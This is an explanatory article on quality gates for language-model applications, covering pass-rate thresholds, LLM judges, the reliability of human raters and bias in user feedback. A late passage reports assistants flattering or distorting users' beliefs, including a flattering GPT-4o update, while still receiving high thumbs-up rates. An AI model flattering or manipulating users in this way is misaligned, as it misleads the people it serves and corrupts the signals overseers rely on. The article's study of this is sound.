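# Automated scores and human ratings as quality gates for language-model applications

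## What is a quality gate for a language-model application, and why do teams use one?

A quality gate is a rule that allows a software release to go out, or a live product to keep running without intervention, only if the product's scores meet stated thresholds. Teams have used such gates on ordinary software for decades to block changes that fail their tests. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them too. Their scores come from simple programs, other language models and people.

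An ordinary software test feeds a program a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct result. LLM applications are hard to test this way. The same question can produce different wording on two runs, and sometimes a different answer. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) notes that this happens even when the model's randomness setting is zero, because of numerical differences in the hardware and in how servers batch requests. Many different answers can also be correct. "Your card arrives on Tuesday" and "Expect the card on Tuesday" deserve the same mark, but a program that compares them as text will report a mismatch.

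The larger problem is that a change to the application can damage cases nobody looked at. A team may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every user's message), switch to a newer model, or alter the retrieval step that looks up documents for the model to use. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a new model version causes such damage. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others, and automatically checked the outputs of successive model versions. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made its outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer-support information. The models date from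 2024, so the rates may well differ today.

Switching to a newer model can still change an application's behavior unexpectedly. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, moved a support assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, and the new version stopped looking up the customer's data before replying. The older model had done this without being told to. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one line to the prompt fixed the problem.

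### One change, followed through a gate

For example, a team building a customer-support assistant for an online shop might score each version before release on a test suite, a fixed set of inputs, in this case 200 customer questions. The team can release a version if at least 85% of its answers pass.

Customers have complained that the replies are too long, so someone adds a line to the prompt asking for shorter ones. The new version then goes through these steps:

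1. The assistant answers all 200 questions.
2. A scorer marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable against a rubric, meaning written criteria. Here the rubric might require the correct refund period, no promise that the shop's policy rules out, and a clear next step for the customer.
3. The team adds up the marks. Suppose 174 answers pass. The pass rate, the share of scored answers marked acceptable, is 87%.
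4. The team compares 87% with the threshold of 85%, and the new version clears it.

Many gates also compare the new version with the old one. Suppose the old prompt passed 181 cases, or 90.5%. The new prompt then scores lower, and a rule that forbids any drop would block it. If the team compared the results case by case, it might find that the shorter replies fixed five answers and broke twelve, mostly by leaving out the return deadline. Each of the twelve is a regression, a loss of quality after a change.

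The outcome of a quality gate is a decision to release the version, hold it back for more work, or, if it is already live, roll back to the previous one. Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a five-part gate with these same outcomes, called promote, hold and rollback.

### Four kinds of score

The cheapest scores come from code, which can check that a reply contains a link, stays under a word limit or parses as valid data. Code can also check what an assistant did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for a refund request in which code confirms that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than $100, and that the ticket was resolved. Code scores the same output the same way every time, but it cannot measure whether an explanation is clear, and it will reject a good answer in a form its author did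 not foresee.

To assess such things, teams use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare another model's answers. In the refund example, the judge checks whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. A judge can assess large volumes of free text, but it makes mistakes, so a team has to check its judgments against human ratings.

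Paid or expert raters are the usual reference for that check. A human label is a person's verdict on an answer, used as the standard for a judge. Experts can catch errors that need knowledge of the business, such as a refund rule that applies only to one type of contract, but they are slow and expensive. Commey estimates that scoring 1,000 answers costs about one cent with exact text matching, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge, and $1,000 or more with people. For the support assistant's 200 cases, that comes to a fraction of a cent, $2 to $10, and at least $200. Human rating takes days, compared with seconds for text matching.

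Users supply the fourth kind of score, through thumbs up or down, star ratings and complaints. This feedback is easy to collect and comes from the people the product is for, but only some of them respond, and a thumbs-down seldom shows what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom collected user feedback. One who worked on legal research found binary ratings of little use, because legal answers can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which. Another described test sessions in which the product did something only loosely related to the request, and the user was delighted by what the engineers called a bug. User ratings therefore measure something real that can differ from correctness.

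Most teams combine these methods. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of AI agents, which are LLM applications that carry out multi-step tasks. Of 31 live or pilot systems, 74% relied on human checks, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules in code. In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of its verdicts.

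### Before release and after

The team runs the 200-case gate before release. The team chose the questions, knows what a good answer looks like, and can test two versions on the same cases, but the gate cannot cover questions that nobody thought to include.

Production monitoring is the continued scoring of real interactions after release. *How to build an LLM evaluation strategy*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes tools for this work, suggests having a judge score 5% to 10% of live traffic. Langfuse's software can send an alert when scores cross a threshold over a set period. Monitoring cannot stop a bad answer, because the scores arrive after the customer has received the reply. It can only prompt someone to fix or withdraw the version that produced it. A drop in the live pass rate is also harder to interpret than a drop on the fixed test suite, because real conversations have no reference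 answers and the mix of questions changes from week to week.

Some teams run an A/B test between the test suite and full release. At Nubank, a new version must match or beat the current one on the test suite before any customer sees it. A random share of customers then gets the new version, and the company compares them with customers who still have the current one. For the card-delivery assistant, that share started at 1%.

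### What the documentation recommends

Gates of this type take very little code. An example script in *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, a manual for the testing tool Promptfoo, calculates the share of scored cases that passed and stops the build if it is below 95%. A stricter example in the same manual stops the build after a single failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line* reference, the tool signals a failure with an exit code, a number that the automated build system reads.

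Langfuse's sample gate, for a support assistant, also uses a 95% threshold. It counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, ignoring spaces at either end. This keeps the sample short, but a real support assistant would constantly fail the gate even when its answers were good.

Google's *Run evaluations*, guidance on its site for Chrome developers, has a more elaborate scheme with five layers:

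| Layer | Inputs | When it runs | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, scored by code | 10 to 30, fixed | Every code merge | 100% |
| Extended unit tests, scored by an LLM judge | About 30, fixed | Before every merge | 100% |
| Regression tests | About 1,000, fixed | Before major deployments | No drop in pass rates or in a weighted score |
| Final exam | 1,000, drawn at random from an unseen pool | Each release candidate | Target scores, with a confidence interval |
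| Human acceptance | Small random sample of outputs | Last step before release | Reviewers' judgment |

The final exam is needed because a team that adjusts its prompt every day to pass the same tests will end up with a prompt that works for little besides those tests. Human reviewers come last partly so that they can check the automated judge. Google advises recalibrating the judge if the reviewers disagree with its results.

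The 100% target for the judge-scored layer looks hard to meet. If a judge wrongly fails just 2% of good answers, and its errors are independent, a flawless application would pass all 30 cases only about 55% of the time. A team would have to keep correcting the judge or the cases until good answers stopped failing.

Many teams have had nothing this formal. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth during 2025, 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Twelve of the 19 practitioners that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product and forming an impression.

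### Combining quality with cost, speed and policy

A support assistant can give excellent answers and still be too slow or too expensive to release. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a system that puts these concerns into one score. It measures up to six things: whether the task succeeded, whether the output obeyed policy, whether the answer stuck to the retrieved documents (faithfulness), whether retrieval found the right documents, cost, and response time. It converts each to a number *m* between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

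R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums include only the measurements available for the task, so two scores may be based on different measurements. The weights depend on the team's priorities. In the speed-first setting, response time has a weight of 0.30 and policy has 0.15, while in the risk-first setting, response time has 0.15 and policy has 0.25.

Policy is also a hard gate, so a version that violates it fails whatever its total score. This rule is needed because, with the speed-first weights, a version that broke policy in every case but was otherwise perfect would still score 0.85.

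Maiorano tested the gate on tickets from two support datasets, using prompts deliberately made worse. One alteration removed safety rules, and the other skewed how the assistant assigned tickets to departments. The gate rejected all four candidates. Removing the rules cut policy compliance by 93 and 97 percentage points, which any gate should catch. On one dataset, the skewed prompt assigned more tickets correctly and completed more tasks than the original, so a gate that measured only task success would have passed it. Maiorano's gate rejected it because policy compliance fell by 8 points.

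The four-out-of-four result is weaker evidence than it looks. Every candidate was bad by design, so the test doesn't show how often the gate would block a harmless change. Maiorano also did not compare the verdicts with human judgments. The gate compared each candidate with a poor baseline. In the larger runs, the LLM sent about 30% of customer-support tickets and 40% of IT tickets to the right department, while a much simpler word-frequency classifier managed 50% and 88%. Passing such a gate shows only that a version is no worse than the last one, which may itself be poor.

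### The case for gates

The main argument for gates is that manual inspection misses failures. In the earlier example, shorter replies broke twelve of the 200 cases. A developer who tries ten of those questions at random will see none of the twelve slightly more than half the time. The full suite always includes all twelve, and a judge can score it for a few dollars, so the team can afford to run it after each edit. Because the questions and rubric stay fixed, a difference between two versions does not depend on which questions someone happened to try.

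Gates also create records. Langfuse, for example, stores the scores from each run, along with the versions of the prompt and test data used. A company can use these records if it later has to show a regulator why it considered a release safe.

Commey's study, a technical report of January 2026 that has since been revised, shows the kind of damage at issue. It tested general-purpose additions to a prompt, the sort a developer might make expecting them to help everywhere. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each worked through three suites of 30 cases: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied text with citations, and following instructions about form. Commey ran five versions of the prompt, once per case, and scored everything with code. These are the passes out of 30 for three of the five:

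| Model and task | Baseline | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The rules that raised Qwen's passes on extraction from 4 to 22 also lowered its passes on cited answers from 26 to 9. A developer who checked only extraction would have seen only the improvement. An overall pass rate would not have helped much either, because with the full prompt Qwen's total rose from 50 to 65 of the 90 cases even though ten fewer cited answers passed. Both models also did worse than baseline on cited answers when another version of the prompt explicitly instructed them to respect each task's format and sources, so contradictory instructions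 don't fully explain the decline.

An earlier round of the study compared two prompts on Llama 3. The "improved" prompt lowered the pass rate from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on cited answers, but raised it from 53.3% to 66.7% on instruction-following. With 15 or 20 cases per suite, each change amounts to two cases. The extraction result also reversed in the larger round, where the baseline prompt passed no cases. A difference in how strictly the two rounds treated stray text around the data would explain the reversal, since the scoring rule can decide which prompt scores higher.

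The models are small and old by current standards, most of the added cases came from templates, and one person wrote the tasks, prompts and checks. The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance, though Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be. The study shows that a plausible improvement can make results on a related task much worse, but not how often this happens in real products.

Informal inspection has some value too. Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable systems, and some of their interviewees used them to work out what a formal test should measure. They also found teams that could not act on their scores, because a low score did not show whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. A gate can stop the shorter replies from going out, but someone still has to read the twelve broken answers to find that the deadline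 is missing.

### From a score to "good enough for users"

Van der Maden and colleagues separate four things that discussions of evaluation often run together. A construct is the quality that matters, such as helpfulness. A measurement is a way of observing it, a metric turns the observation into a number, and a criterion sets the level that counts as good. The support assistant's gate has all four, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the conclusion. For a pass rate of 87% to mean that the assistant is good enough for customers, all of the following have to be true:

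1. The rubric describes what customers need. A reply can state the refund policy perfectly and leave the customer no closer to a refund.
2. The people who supply the human labels apply the rubric carefully and mostly agree with each other.
3. The LLM judge gives the marks that those people would have given.
4. The 200 questions resemble the ones customers ask.
5. Two hundred cases, answered once each, are enough to estimate the true pass rate.
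6. The 26 failures are not concentrated in one group of customers or one dangerous kind of error.
7. The threshold of 85% suits the stakes. Fifteen bad answers in a hundred may be tolerable for questions about opening hours and unacceptable for disputed charges.
8. The assistant, the judge and the customers' questions stay much the same after release.

A company can check whether its tests track customer satisfaction by comparing test scores with what customers later report. Gupta and colleagues did this for ten versions of Nubank's card-delivery assistant, using a survey that asks customers right after a support conversation whether they would recommend the service. Versions with lower failure rates on the tests got better survey results. The two that reduced failures most, by 20 to 25 percentage points, gained 37 points in the survey over the original version, while one that had barely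 improved on the tests gained almost nothing. This is good evidence that a carefully built set of tests can track customer satisfaction, at least for one assistant at one company. However, the survey covered only versions that had already passed the tests. Nubank had used the scores to drop unpromising versions beforehand, and nobody knows how customers would have rated them.

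## How dependable are the human ratings that everything else is checked against?

Teams check LLM judges against human labels, usually because they have nothing better. Sometimes they can consult an independent fact, such as a shop's actual refund period. But for most of what a support rubric covers, such as whether an explanation is clear, people's judgment is the only standard. A human label is also a measurement, and a second person may label the same answer differently. If the labels are wrong, a judge that repeats their errors will look more accurate than one that avoids them.

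### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is to have two people rate the same answers separately and count how often they agree. That count can mislead when nearly everything passes. Suppose two raters each mark 100 of the support assistant's answers. Each passes 90, and they agree on 84:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
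| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% sounds respectable. But two people who passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative if raters agree less often than expected by chance. If each rater had passed 50 answers instead of 90 and they had still agreed on 84, pₑ would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

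The low kappa points to real disagreement about which answers are bad. Each rater failed ten answers, but they agreed on only two of them. Either rater's labels give a pass rate of 90%, which clears the 85% gate. But a developer fixing the failures would get a mostly different list from each rater, and so would anyone testing whether a judge catches bad answers.

Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare, because a few verdicts then determine its value. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* They gave a university English course a tool that comments on students' writing errors, and four experienced teachers rated 581 of its comments. The teachers almost always agreed that a comment told the student what to do, with pass rates of 99% or more. Yet their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more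 than two raters and for graded scores, was −0.004. No teacher failed more than two comments in any batch, and the teachers seldom failed the same ones.

Other coefficients, such as Gwet's AC1, estimate chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 is 0.80 and kappa is 0.11. A team should therefore look at how many answers its raters agree are failures, as well as the coefficient. It can also add suspected bad answers to the sample so that raters have enough cases on which they might disagree.

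For scores on a scale, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise. One version applies to a single rater's scores, and another, normally higher, applies to the average of several raters' scores.

### Trained experts disagree too

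Law exams are a good test of expert rating, since the graders are qualified and work from a shared rubric. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reviewers graded 45 case solutions. A third were written by people unaided, a third by people using AI, and a third by LLMs. Each solution got three blind reviews on a 100-point rubric with a pass mark of 50. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

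The ICC for the average of the three reviews was still high, at 0.84. The standard formula for converting this to the ICC for a single reviewer gives about 0.64. The reviewers mostly agreed on which solutions were strong and which were weak, but whether a solution near the pass mark passed could depend on who reviewed it.

Large disagreements between graders are normal for German law exams. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' exams on the national 18-point scale. The top and bottom marks for an exam averaged 6.47 points apart, and only 42% of marks fell within one point of that exam's mean. BenGER's three reviewers were 5.2 points apart on the same scale, which is worse agreement than in Hufeld's study because the range of marks widens with more graders.

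In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council gave the same 15 essay answers marks out of 10. Although all three had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer, they gave one essay scores of 1, 7 and 8.

Alpha was 0.36 for the whole set, 0.75 for the ten answers to two of the questions, and −0.34 for the five answers to the third. In three of those five, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but did not cite the legal exception that decides the case. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but there is no rule for a missing citation. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and the other two did not.

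A disagreement like this could decide whether an application is released. With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, roughly the real exam's standard, the strictest examiner passed nine of the same 15 answers (60%), the next passed 12 (80%) and the most lenient passed 14 (93%). If release required a pass rate of 85%, only the most lenient examiner's ratings would meet it.

With only fifteen answers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall alpha is wide, running from −0.09 to 0.71. The examiners also had no calibration round, in which graders mark practice answers together and settle their differences. The researchers deliberately left it out to measure the uncalibrated expert opinion that benchmarks often rely on. The examiners would probably have agreed more if they had first discussed a few essays.

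### Mistakes and differences of standard

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. A tired rater may overlook a wrong refund period, for example, and correct the rating when a colleague points it out. Other disagreements remain after discussion. When Coyne and colleagues went over the ratings with the teachers who had given them, they found cases in which each teacher kept the original rating and gave a reason for it.

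A team can distinguish rater mistakes from an ambiguous rubric by returning disputed answers to the raters with the relevant line of the rubric. A rater who made a mistake will usually change the mark. If both raters keep their marks and can explain them, the rubric probably allows both readings.

Adding raters helps with only one of these problems. Independent slips tend to cancel out, but when raters apply different standards, a vote only counts how many raters hold each view. A majority vote would pass the Thai essay that scored 1, 7 and 8, and would discard a qualified examiner's judgment that it was nearly worthless. The mean is 5.3, which under the regulation stands for "acceptable" reasoning, a description none of the three examiners chose. A team that then picks the LLM judge closest to the majority will lose the minority reading for good, and none of the 26 LLM judges in the Thai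 study reproduced it.

The support assistant's rubric has the same weakness. It requires a clear next step for the customer but has no rule about return deadlines, which the shorter replies tended to leave out. Suppose ten of the 26 failed replies are fine apart from the missing deadline. The rubric allows a rater to pass or fail those ten, so the pass rate would be 87% with a strict rater and 92% with a lenient one.

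### Standards that move during rating

Even a single rater may revise their criteria as they grade more outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that turns thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades into automated checks. In the sample task, an LLM picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

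Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

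Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and used GPT-3.5. The researchers doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their standards to the particular outputs they saw.

Later studies found the same behavior. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), practitioners using another evaluation tool often made their criteria more specific as they went, though some made them broader. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that subject experts tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It also raises the question of whether the experts were discovering what they cared about or just reacting to the outputs in front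 of them.

A rater's standards may change during grading, which can make a gate better or worse. A rater who realises at answer 40 that a missing deadline leaves customers stranded has improved the rubric. But if the rater starts to regard deadlines as optional after seeing 40 replies without one, the standard has dropped to fit the product, and the pass rate will rise with no change in the assistant. Drift can also create a false difference between versions. If someone grades all the old version's answers on Monday and all the new version's on Tuesday, any overnight change in their standards will look like a change in quality. Shuffling the two sets together and hiding which version produced each answer prevents this. After revising the rubric, the rater should regrade the earlier answers.

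### Confident, long and agreeable answers

Drift changes marks from one day to the next, but some errors push every rater in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several LLMs answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident.

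Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. That figure is harder to interpret, because good answers may tend to sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. An overall rating can therefore stay high while answers become less accurate.

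Asking raters about each kind of error separately did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer beside a question it didn't belong to. Raters caught these mismatches more than 97% of the time, but they also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, even though being off-topic does not make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have lowered their other ratings.

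The models and the crowdworkers' task are now dated, but newer evidence is similar. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who gave more weight to apparent effort and length than to accuracy, and who often confused one criterion with another. Over two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria but did not necessarily judge better. The account is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many points a long answer gains. The risk for the support team is that raters will miss a wrong refund period in a warm, fluent and detailed reply when they would have caught the same error in a clumsy one.

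### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Feedback buttons collect ratings from users instead of hired raters, but very few users press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations. In Coyne and colleagues' writing course, students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Only 259 of the 1,899 students rated any comments, and the median among ten heavy users was 18.5 ratings.

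A low response rate would matter less if the people who clicked were typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that whether someone clicks depends on how good the answer was, which is the thing the team wants to measure. If *q* is the share of satisfied users, and *r₊* and *r₋* are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click, then the share of thumbs-up among all clicks is:

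q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

Suppose the support assistant satisfies 87% of 10,000 customers, and that 1% of satisfied customers click thumbs up and 5% of dissatisfied ones click thumbs down. The team receives 87 thumbs up and 65 thumbs down, so 57% of the ratings are positive. An assistant that satisfied only 57% of customers would produce the same figure if both groups clicked equally often, so the team cannot tell the two assistants apart from the clicks alone.

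Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, simulated such biases on a public dataset. The plain average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction came within 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how often people press each button. Without that information, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a live product whose quality was 34% based on feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate from their own earlier publication on the method, not an independent check.

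No standard correction will work for every product, because even the direction of the bias varies. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that unhappy users click more, but in the writing course, 92% of the students' ratings were likes. The teachers rated a system that filled in fixed templates 3.1 out of 5, well below the 4.4 and 4.5 they gave the two LLM-based systems. The students' ratings were 90% likes for the template system and 93% and 95% for the other two, so an 85% threshold on likes would have passed all three. Coyne and colleagues found no significant link between the students' and teachers' ratings of individual comments.

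Satisfaction ratings also miss errors that the user can't see. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of AI feedback on their solutions at an average of 4.3 out of 5 when it was right and 4.0 when it was wrong. Only nine students in that comparison had received wrong feedback, so the study could have missed a real difference. A customer who is told the wrong refund period may similarly click thumbs up before discovering the error.

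Users may prefer answers that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Thumbs-up rates were above average for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of those users had already expressed regret. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, but the result fits OpenAI's experience in 2025 with a flattering GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests.

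User feedback is more useful for finding problems than for estimating a pass rate. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that an LLM revised with and without seeing the user's complaint. Revisions made with the complaint fixed the problem more often, although an LLM judge usually preferred those made without it. Users evidently know things about their own needs that are hard to infer from the conversation. A support team can therefore read every thumbs-down to find problems, and estimate its live pass rate from a random sample of conversations that people or an LLM judge have scored.

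Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. Nam and colleagues had an LLM classify the tone of developers' messages and got a positive or negative signal from about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as from the feedback buttons. The LLM's labels matched human readings 75% of the time. Tone has the same limitation as the buttons, because a user can be pleased with an answer that is subtly wrong.

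### Getting better labels

Clarifying the rubric is usually the improvement that takes the least work. The Thai examiners agreed well on questions that the regulation covered. If the support team adds a line requiring every reply about returns to state the deadline, raters will have no reason to disagree about those ten replies. Someone with authority over the returns policy has to choose that line, because the raters were disagreeing about what the shop owes its customers. A more detailed rubric does not guarantee agreement, though. BenGER's rubric had ten separately scored dimensions, and its reviewers were still 24 points apart.

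Yes-or-no questions help when raters can check the answer. In Coyne and colleagues' study, teachers reached an alpha of 0.70 on whether a correction was valid and 0.65 on whether the explanation was factually right, compared with 0.45 when they rated overall quality on a scale. But alpha was only 0.04 on the yes-or-no question of whether a student would understand the comment, partly because nearly every comment passed. Yes-or-no marks also don't record how serious a failure is, so a missing link counts the same as a wrong refund amount.

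Adding raters reduces random error, with diminishing returns. If one rater's ICC is ρ, the average of *k* raters' scores has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For BenGER's ICC of 0.64, this gives 0.84 with three raters and 0.90 with five. At Commey's estimate of at least $1 per human rating, having three raters score the 200-case suite would cost $600 or more each time. Adding raters will not remove a bias they all share, such as trust in a confident tone.

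In adjudication, raters discuss the cases they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides. Nam and colleagues settled the labels for their tone classifier by discussion, after two of them had rated independently and reached a kappa of 0.72. Adjudication catches mistakes and often exposes gaps in the rubric, but it can also let the most senior or most stubborn person set the standard. The final label doesn't show whether anyone objected. Keeping the original ratings alongside it preserves that information and takes no extra work.

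Those ratings also let a team report how its raters split. Nagl and colleagues recommend treating expert grades as a distribution instead of a single correct value. For the support assistant, three raters might produce this:

| Raters who passed the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| All three | 162 |
| Two | 12 |
| One | 8 |
| None | 18 |

By majority vote, 174 answers pass, which is 87%, as before. If all three raters must pass an answer, the rate is 81% and the gate blocks the release. If one rater is enough, it is 91%. The team still has to decide whether to release the version, but it now knows that the outcome depends on 20 disputed answers. That is few enough for whoever is responsible for the returns policy to read and rule on.

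## How far can a language model's score of another model's answer be trusted?

Having three people rate the support assistant's 200 answers costs at least $600 each time, so the team will probably use an LLM judge for most versions and reserve human raters for checking the judge. How much checking the judge needs depends on the mistakes it makes and how the team uses its scores.

### How an LLM judge works

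The prompt for an LLM judge contains the customer's question, the assistant's answer and the rubric. The model generates a verdict in a fixed format, often after a short explanation, and a program stores it. For one of the shorter replies, the output might be "fail", with a note that the return deadline is missing. Some prompts also include a reference answer written or approved by a person. The judge then only has to compare the two answers and needs no other information about the shop's refund period.

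A judge can mark a single answer, either as pass or fail or on a numeric scale. It can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The 85% gate counts passes, so it needs marks for single answers. Comparison is better for testing whether a new prompt improves on the old one. Much of the research on judges uses comparisons, so its figures are only a rough guide to how a judge will perform on a pass-or-fail gate.

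Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* lists a judge's parts as a model, its settings, a system prompt and a grading prompt. Changing any of them can change the scores. AI4RA's *LLM as a judge the importance of harshness*, from the University of Idaho, describes a judge that was too lenient to reveal subtle flaws, so its developer added three lines telling the model to be a harsh evaluator. If the support team made a similar edit, its pass rate could drop below 85% with no change in the assistant. A claim that a model "agrees with people 84% of the time" therefore applies only to the model version, prompt, scale and settings that were tested.

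A judge may also depart from its rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its marks on the separate criteria. The unexplained part comes from something outside the rubric. A support reply could get full marks for its refund period, policy and next step but still fail overall, and the developer wouldn't know what to fix.

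### Agreement with people

LLM judges became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. In their best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time (as recounted in Soumik, 2026, *Judging the Judges*). GPT-4 is long out of date, but teams still quote similar figures to justify using a judge.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and compared them with the labels in three public datasets. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of answers with experts' preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 items, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. These are the results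 for seven of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
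| Mixtral 8x22B | 80% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance agreement, which kappa removes, can't explain the whole gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They estimate chance agreement at about one in three, and at that level a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the 0.5 they found.

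Ties probably explain most of the rest. Norman and colleagues' raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. Soumik's study counted ties in both figures. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had called a tie, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human label 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Norman and colleagues report 83% and 0.45 for the same model, so the kappas are almost identical but the raw figures are 17 points apart. In Soumik's test the model called only 3% of pairs a tie, so a support team that uses such a judge to compare two prompts can expect it to pick winners among replies that people consider equally good.

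The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records what people preferred, while JudgeBench tests whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. A judge of refund replies needs some ability to do both, and a good MT-Bench score is little evidence that it can recognise correct answers.

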